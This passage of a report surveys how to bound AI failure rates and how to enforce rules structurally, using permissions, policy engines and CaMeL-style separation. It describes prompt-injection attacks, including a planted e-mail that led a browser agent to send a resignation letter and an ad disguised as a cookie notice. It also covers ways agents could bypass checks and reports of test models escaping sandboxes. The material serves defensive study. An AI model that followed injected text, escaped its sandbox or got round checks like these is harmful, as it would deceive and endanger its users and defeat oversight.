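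Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because a search for inputs that produce the rare output can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

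Later work supports their concern. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the methods on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, because it found no input that produced them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. They conclude that the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates.

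These results are far from a usable safety estimate for a commercial model. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, while the failures people fear involve long replies or series of actions.

### Forecasting from the worst test inputs

Jones and colleagues tried to predict how a model would fail once it received far more prompts than in testing, using the test prompts that came closest to causing a failure. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If prompt i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

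1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few prompts with high probabilities often account for much of this risk, and a small test may not include them. The forecast therefore extrapolates from the ten worst test prompts. It assumes that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is about 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

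The main experiments tested Claude models from 2024 with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method underestimated the risk for the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts.

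A factor of ten is a wide margin for a guarantee, but a developer could still use the forecasts to anticipate a failure that hasn't yet appeared. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and both sets always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Angell and colleagues later combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates for individual requests, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new requests.

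### High-Confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a statistical test into training. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a second learned model, the cost model, for harmfulness. It divides the prompts into two sets and trains a candidate on the first, with a stricter limit on cost than the final test requires. It then scores the candidate's replies to the second set and calculates an upper limit for the average cost:

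upper limit = average cost + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of replies, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t distribution for the chosen confidence level. With 4,000 replies, a standard deviation of 5 and 90 per cent confidence, the upper limit is about 0.1 above the measured average. If the upper limit is at or below the threshold τ, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

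Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which the developer chooses. The average is over prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, and over the model's replies to them. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for a large sample.

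The theorem therefore limits the average score from a learned model, not the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose τ is 0, and 90 replies in 100 score −5 while the other ten score +20. The average is −2.5, so the model could pass even though one reply in ten is very harmful. The guarantee also covers only one run of the method. If a developer kept training unsafe candidates and testing each on new data with δ at 0.1, the chance that at least one would pass could reach 65 per cent after ten runs.

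In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and δ set to 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, so they barely confirm the promised 10 per cent limit. The trials also reused data from one pool. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials don't show that the test can catch a bad model.

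### Certifiable Safe RLHF

The proof in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is about optimisation and involves no statistical test. The method trains the model to maximise

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

where d is the permitted average cost and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The theorem states that, at the exact optimum, the average cost is at most d + ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. A model that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty larger than any reward could make up for. The proof takes the average reward of the best model within the limit to be at least zero. If it can be negative, λ may have to be twice as large.

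The cost is again a learned score, between 0 and 1, averaged over the training prompts. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and the researchers added a KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out. They also chose λ by experiment instead of calculating it from R_max. If rewards could reach 10, a λ of 30 would only limit the excess to 0.33. In the experiments, a λ of 30 brought all the replies below the safety threshold but made many of them much less helpful.

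A second result in the paper applies to single replies. A program generates N candidates and picks the one with the highest reward minus penalty. If at least one candidate has a cost of d or less, and λ is large enough, the chosen reply has a cost of at most d + ε. This is stronger than a limit on the average cost, and it holds for any prompt that yields such a candidate, including an attacker's. But it limits only the cost model's score.

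### Why an attacker voids an average-case bound

The rule of three and the theorems about average cost all concern an average over some distribution of inputs. Suppose the company knows that the assistant fails on at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary e-mails. If one kind of e-mail makes up 1 per cent of the mail, the assistant can fail on up to 30 per cent of that kind, because 30 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.3 per cent. If a kind makes up 0.3 per cent or less, the assistant can fail on it every time and stay within the limit. An attacker who finds a kind that always causes a failure can send only that kind, and the assistant will then fail on every message the attacker sends.

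A hard guarantee covers every input, however rare, for one defined event. Published attack success rates are averages over the attacks that the testers tried. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the paper's own cost model still rated 14 of 120 replies to unseen jailbreak prompts as unsafe after training, compared with 98 for an earlier method.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to use an average failure rate to rule out worst-case failures. Testers could choose a distribution that includes every input the model might receive, then show that the total probability of failure is smaller than the probability of any single input. That would rule out failure on every input. However, if all 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token e-mails were equally likely, testers would have to show that the probability of failure was below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the benchmark for tiny models stops at 10⁻⁹. A distribution concentrated on plausible e-mails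 would require less extreme estimates, but testers would have to be right about what attackers might write.

### When the model, the prompt or the users change

A failure rate applies to the particular combination of weights, system prompt, tools and users that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the old tests provide little evidence about the new one. Even adding a line to the system prompt can change the rate. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and used them to forecast how often a rare prompt would lead the model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off.

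The failure rate can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1 per cent of English e-mails and 5 per cent of Italian ones. If Italian e-mails grow from 1 to 20 per cent of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 0.15 to 1.08 per cent. A company can calculate the new rate if it has measured each language separately, but not from the old overall rate alone. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may also rephrase requests to evade detection, and leave such changes to future work.

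Continued testing helps. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts with data from real use, and the company could check a random sample of its mail every month. Each sample would cover the previous month, so the checks would detect gradual changes better than a sudden attack.

### When the judge is wrong

A test with no recorded failures is weaker evidence if the judge misses some. The judge in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. If a similar judge flagged no failures in 1,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.39 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. To find the failures a judge misses, people have to check a sample of the replies it passed, not only the ones it flagged.

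This correction assumes that the judge misses failures at random. When the same learned model guides the training and then judges the result, the language model may learn to produce the harmful replies that the judge misses. HC-RLHF is vulnerable to this because one cost model does both jobs. Testing on new prompts doesn't fix the problem, because the cost model would still miss the same kinds of harmful reply. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the cost model passed 898 replies as safe, and human reviewers judged 56 of them, or about 6 per cent, to be unsafe.

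The company can detect some failures with ordinary code instead of a learned judge. The code can compare the mail server's log with the list of approvals and count every message sent without approval. Deciding whether a message contained customer data is harder, and a mistake there would make the measured rate wrong.

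## What does structural enforcement guarantee, and where does it stop?

Structural enforcement can guarantee that a defined event won't happen, whatever the model writes, as long as the enforcing code works and covers every route to that event. The four main methods are blocking tokens that would break a format, withholding permissions, checking each proposed action against the steps before it, and keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. Each guarantee is narrower than what a company usually wants. For example, code can ensure that the e-mail assistant never sends a message without a recorded approval, but it can't ensure that the message is true.

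### Constrained decoding

Programs often exchange data in JSON, a text format with strict rules about brackets, quotation marks and commas. One misplaced bracket can make a record useless to the program that receives it. A developer can add a schema, which lists the fields a record must contain and the kind of value each may hold.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how masking prevents this. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid record. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. Suppose the record has one field, called "value". The record must open with a curly bracket, but once the model has begun to write the field's name, another curly bracket would be invalid, so the software rules it out. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which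 can keep track of brackets nested to any depth. Some other tools use finite-state machines, which generally can't do this.

In the post's tests on complex schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, followed the schema less than 40 per cent of the time. A GPT-4o model that OpenAI had trained to understand schemas scored 93 per cent, and the same model with masking scored 100 per cent. The first figure is the closest to a result for prompting alone, but OpenAI doesn't say how it prompted the older model, and the newer one was probably better in other ways too. Comparing the 93 and 100 per cent scores shows the effect of masking more clearly, because nothing else changed.

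If each record had a 93 per cent chance of being valid and failures were independent, an agent that needed ten valid records in a row would get them about 48 per cent of the time. Models have improved since 2024, but the 100 per cent result doesn't depend on model quality. It follows from how the software picks tokens, so the test mainly checks that the software works.

OpenAI lists some exceptions to the guarantee. A reply that reaches its length limit may stop halfway through a record. The model may refuse an unsafe request, and the software then labels the reply as a refusal. At the time, the guarantee also didn't cover cases where the model requested several tools at once.

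A valid format doesn't guarantee that the content is true. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for last May's late orders, and the schema lets the model query only the orders table and seven named columns. The model can't request a table of passwords, but it can still enter the wrong year. If a form requires a phone number in digits and the customer never gave one, the mask forces the model to make one up, unless the developer has also allowed an answer such as "unknown".

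### Permissions

Unlike a mask, which limits what the model can write, a permission limits what an account can do. Kaptein and colleagues express a permission as a function that gives a proposed action a violation score of 0 if its type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. The function ignores the content of the action and everything that came before, so nothing an attacker writes can change the result.

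The strength of the guarantee depends on where the check happens. Suppose the company removes the send function from the assistant's tools but leaves the assistant's account with permission to send. If the assistant can also run code, it could write its own function for sending mail. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this kind of bypass, and recommend either limiting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A check at the mail server would stop both the original tool and the function the assistant wrote. But the assistant could still post customer data to a website, because the check only covers e-mail.

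David C advises choosing permissions on the assumption that an injected instruction can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The assistant would have no access to the customer database while it read a stranger's e-mail. That would prevent the leak, but the assistant also couldn't look up a genuine customer's account to answer them unless it could first verify who had written.

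OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that broad permissions made possible. A model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent planted a malicious e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. An agent that could save drafts but not send them might have written the letter, but couldn't have sent it. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need for the task, which also withholds permissions.

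### Runtime policies on sequences of actions

To catch harmful combinations of permitted steps, a runtime policy engine looks at four things before every action: which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and a record shared by all the company's agents. For each rule it calculates a violation score π between 0 and 1. With m rules, the combined score is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − π_m)

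If the scores were true and independent probabilities, v would be the chance that the action breaks at least one rule.

In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, an agent reads customer records, looks up competitors' prices on the web and e-mails the resulting report to someone outside the company. Two of their rules apply. The approval rule scores 1 if the agent proposes an external action and no human approval is on record. The data rule's score is the highest sensitivity level of anything the agent has read, divided by the maximum level on the scale. The table applies these rules to the example, using invented sensitivity levels from 0 to 4.

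| Step | Highest sensitivity so far | Approval rule | Data rule | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records (level 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read public prices (level 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose an external e-mail | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Propose it again after approval | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The engine stops the first attempt because the combined score is 1. If the agent had proposed the e-mail before reading any customer records, the data rule would have scored 0.

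The last row shows a difficulty with graduated scores. Approval doesn't change what the agent has read, so the data rule still scores 0.75. If the company stops everything above 0.5, the approved e-mail can't go out. With a limit of 0.9 it can, but then the data rule's score is too low to stop the e-mail, approved or not. Scores also accumulate across rules. Ten rules that each score 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine may block an action that no single rule would block. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and add that nobody yet has enough data to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of a violation.

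Even the approval rule has a gap because, as the paper words it, any earlier approval satisfies it. An employee who approved a harmless e-mail at the start of a task would therefore allow every later e-mail, including one that an attacker had dictated. A safer rule would tie each approval to one recipient and one exact text.

A rule of this kind gives a hard guarantee only if every action must pass through the engine. Kaptein and colleagues contrast this with voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine but could skip the call. Their example of a working system is a product from Kyvvu, a company two of them belong to. Agents using it call the engine before each step, but this counts as enforcement only if an agent's own code can't leave out the call.

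The engine also needs correct sensitivity labels, and it must block all actions if it fails. It must detect each step an agent takes. If an agent runs a script and the engine records only "run script", it will miss any e-mail the script sends.

Simple rules can greatly reduce known risks. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, gives agents access to resources such as cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings and e-mail accounts. It reports that adding seven rules for these resources to a standard set cut the attack success rate to zero, with little loss of performance on 123 ordinary tasks. But the researchers wrote the rules for the risks in their own benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about risks they hadn't thought of.

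Robotics engineers use a similar arrangement, which Ramnauth and colleagues propose as a template for language systems. A learned controller proposes each movement, and a separate layer, called a shield, blocks movements that would break a rule such as "don't touch the stove". The shield needs a model of the robot's state and of what each movement will change. If a sensor gives the wrong position for the arm, the shield can fail. Rules on a mail server are easier to enforce because the server has exact data on which account is sending a message and to whom. Nobody has a comparable model of a conversation with a distressed pupil, one of the settings in which Ramnauth and colleagues work.

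### Separating instructions from data

In 2023 Willison proposed separating instructions from data by dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and plans the actions, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a customer's invoice to the address given in the customer's latest e-mail. Following the description by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

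1. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, asks the quarantined model to find the address, and sends the invoice there. It writes the whole program before any model has read the e-mail.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns an address.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
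4. Before the invoice goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient and the contents against a security policy.

If the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the customer database, the assistant doesn't forward it, because the program has no line that does this and the model that wrote the program never receives the e-mail. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan.

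Untrusted text can still affect the values in the plan and which of its existing branches runs. For example, an attacker might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The security policy is meant to catch this by allowing the invoice to be sent only to people with a right to read it. The full guarantee therefore assumes a trustworthy user request, a suitable policy, and an interpreter that tracks every value correctly.

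This design also prevents some legitimate work. If the employee says "do whatever the customer asks in this e-mail", the necessary actions are described in the untrusted text, which the planner can't read.

### What the separation costs

AgentDojo, a common test for such systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, along with injected instructions meant to hijack the agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a new system on the whole test. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks on and off. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, whose checks are always on.

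| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 tasks | CaMeL | 30% |
| All 97 tasks | SecureClaw | 61% |
| Banking | CaMeL, policy checks off | 67–71%, depending on the model |
| Banking | CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% |
| Banking | Randori, checks on | 65–75%, depending on the model |

None of the 629 attacks in the first comparison succeeded against CaMeL, and with its policy checks on, it also resisted every attack in the banking runs that finished. However, both comparisons come from researchers presenting a rival system, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. The banking figures are also imprecise because there were so few tasks, with a margin of error of nearly 27 points for the 37.5 per cent.

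Many of the legitimate tasks that structural enforcement blocks involve acting on untrusted data, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. A strict policy blocks the payment whether or not the bill is genuine.

The privileged model must write a program to handle results it hasn't seen, which itself reduces task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this by running CaMeL without any security policy on 112 professional tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to be better at planning ahead, so this loss should shrink over time.

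The performance loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for everything that might appear on the screen, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

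Garby and colleagues reduced the burden of the policy checks by allowing explicit exceptions. They wrote Randori in a small programming language that labels every value, for example as "untrusted" or "secret", and carries the labels through every operation. They proved that untrusted data can't influence trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes, and checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The theorem holds whatever the model writes. But Randori may mark certain data as trusted when it writes its plan, before it has seen any of that data, and the protection no longer applies to those values.

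Without these exceptions, task completion fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 65 to 54 per cent with another. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded with the exceptions in place. In both, the user had told the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, and the labels couldn't show that the bill was false.

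A good result on such a test doesn't always show that the policy checks work. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the task's plan would never use. Separating the planner from the data was generally enough to defeat those attacks, so only the remaining third tested the checks properly.

### Rules that nobody can state exactly

Suppose a company wants its assistant not to mislead customers. A customer asks whether her refund has gone through, and the assistant replies, "We processed your request on Monday." That is true, but the company rejected the request. A program can check the date against the database, but it has no exact test for whether the reply will mislead her.

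The company could enforce a cruder rule, such as requiring any reply about a refund to contain the word "approved", "rejected" or "pending", whichever matches the database. This would prevent that particular misunderstanding, but it wouldn't stop a reply from exaggerating a product's benefits. The company would have to write another rule for each new kind of misleading reply it discovered.

In Ramnauth and colleagues' settings, even a list of forbidden replies would often be wrong, because the same words can comfort one person and upset another. Rules such as "avoid medical advice" also need a definition of what counts as medical advice. A program can block a list of drug names, but then the assistant can't confirm that a pharmacy order has arrived.

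### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, with one giving orders to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it, because each agent treats the agent above it as its user. If that agent passes on text from an untrusted source in its orders, the agent below treats it as a trusted instruction.

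They prove that this gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, if agents can use one tool's results in their next request. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The unprotected models differed widely, with 36 per cent of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the fixed attacks in the test.

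The same difficulty can arise with business rules. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where the advisers know about deals that the traders mustn't hear about. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they may pass information about the deal to the trading side. A policy engine can prevent this if it records what both agents have seen, but not if each department runs a separate engine.

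### Learned components and human reviewers

Suppose a classifier decides which e-mails contain customer data and so need approval. If it recognises 98 per cent of them, the company's rule holds for only 98 per cent of such e-mails in ordinary use, and for fewer if an attacker learns what the classifier misses. The company could avoid the classifier by requiring approval for every e-mail the assistant writes after opening the customer database. That restores the hard guarantee for data from the database, but employees have to approve many harmless e-mails.

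Agents that work through a screen can't easily avoid learned components. A security policy can refer to a function such as "send e-mail" because its meaning is fixed, but a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore rely on a learned model to identify what is on the screen, and an attacker can fool it. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on the advertisement because it is following its plan for dismissing such notices.

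The researchers tried two safeguards. One compares the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other uses a second model as a check. They also designed attacks to exploit each one's weaknesses, and concluded that any defence against such deception will be probabilistic. The guarantee that no one can add actions to the plan still holds, but a planned click can do nearly anything, depending on what is on the screen.

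Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that human approval helps only when a fixed set of rules screens requests first, because people become tired and less careful when they review too many cases. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many requests. The paper proposes a fixed budget for approvals, which would limit how many chances an attacker gets to catch a reviewer off guard. Once the budget is used up, though, legitimate requests would presumably have to wait too.

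The same paper argues that repeated, adaptive attacks will eventually get past learned guardrails, but that their success against a sound rule-based monitor levels off at what the rules permit. The attacks that still succeed would mostly be manipulation within the rules, such as the false bill that Randori paid.

### Errors in code and configuration

A guarantee also depends on the software that implements it. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter lost track of a value's origin, and a way for information to escape through surrounding code that did no tracking. Their proof rules out such errors inside their own interpreter, but it doesn't cover whether sources are labelled correctly. If a developer marks a public web page as trusted, the system will treat it as trusted.

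In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems from environments meant to isolate them, in some cases because the environments were misconfigured.

Once engineers find a missing permission check, they can add it, and it then applies to every request that takes that route. Retraining a model on a successful attack makes similar attacks less likely to work, but doesn't show which variations will still succeed. However, an attacker who finds a missing permission check can exploit it every time until someone adds it, whereas a model that resists an attack 99 times in 100 offers some protection even if nobody has noticed the weakness.

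### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. David C argues that even training a model to respect a boundary between instructions and data only adds the idea of a boundary to a system that doesn't have one. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting, and says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

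The two posts also emphasise different defences. David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too great. David C also warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI's post is mostly about training the browser agent to resist attacks, although OpenAI also uses monitoring and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's stated goal is for users to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

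OpenAI's choice partly reflects its product. A browser agent has to work on websites nobody has listed in advance, and strict separation would probably prevent much of what people want it to do. The e-mail company has a narrower task and can decide beforehand which actions it needs. OpenAI claims that its training materially reduces the risk, but it is describing its own product, and the post gives no success rates.

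CaMeL doesn't refute either of these views. The quarantined model can still obey an injected instruction and return false information, but CaMeL prevents that instruction from adding an action to the plan. Nobody has come close to solving prompt injection in the sense that no model will ever follow injected text. For some systems, though, developers can prevent injected text from causing an unauthorised payment, provided that they can define "unauthorised" and accept the loss of some tasks.

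Advocates of external enforcement go further and argue that safeguards inside the model don't count as enforcement. Kaptein and colleagues say the same even of checks written in ordinary code if they run within the agent's own process, because an agent that can write code might bypass them. They have a commercial interest in external policy engines. Similarly, Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both include people from a firm called AI Sequrity Company. Anyone can check their reasoning about what each design can prevent, so independent tests are needed more for their figures on how much useful work remains possible.

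### Does open-ended conduct depend on training?

The opposite view is that only training can cover conduct nobody can specify in advance. When the assistant writes to a customer whose husband has just died, no permission or schema determines whether the letter is kind. The company can't list every situation that calls for tact, so it has to rely on what the model has learned.

Ramnauth and colleagues accept much of this reasoning, but they don't conclude that training before release is enough. In their system, a second model judges the first one's replies, and a school or therapist can adjust the criteria without retraining the first.

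The second model is also trained, so the view is right that judging whether a letter is kind takes a learned model or a person. That doesn't mean the model that writes the letter has to be the one that judges it, or that it should be able to send it. The company can let the assistant write freely and have the mail server hold every letter until an employee releases it.
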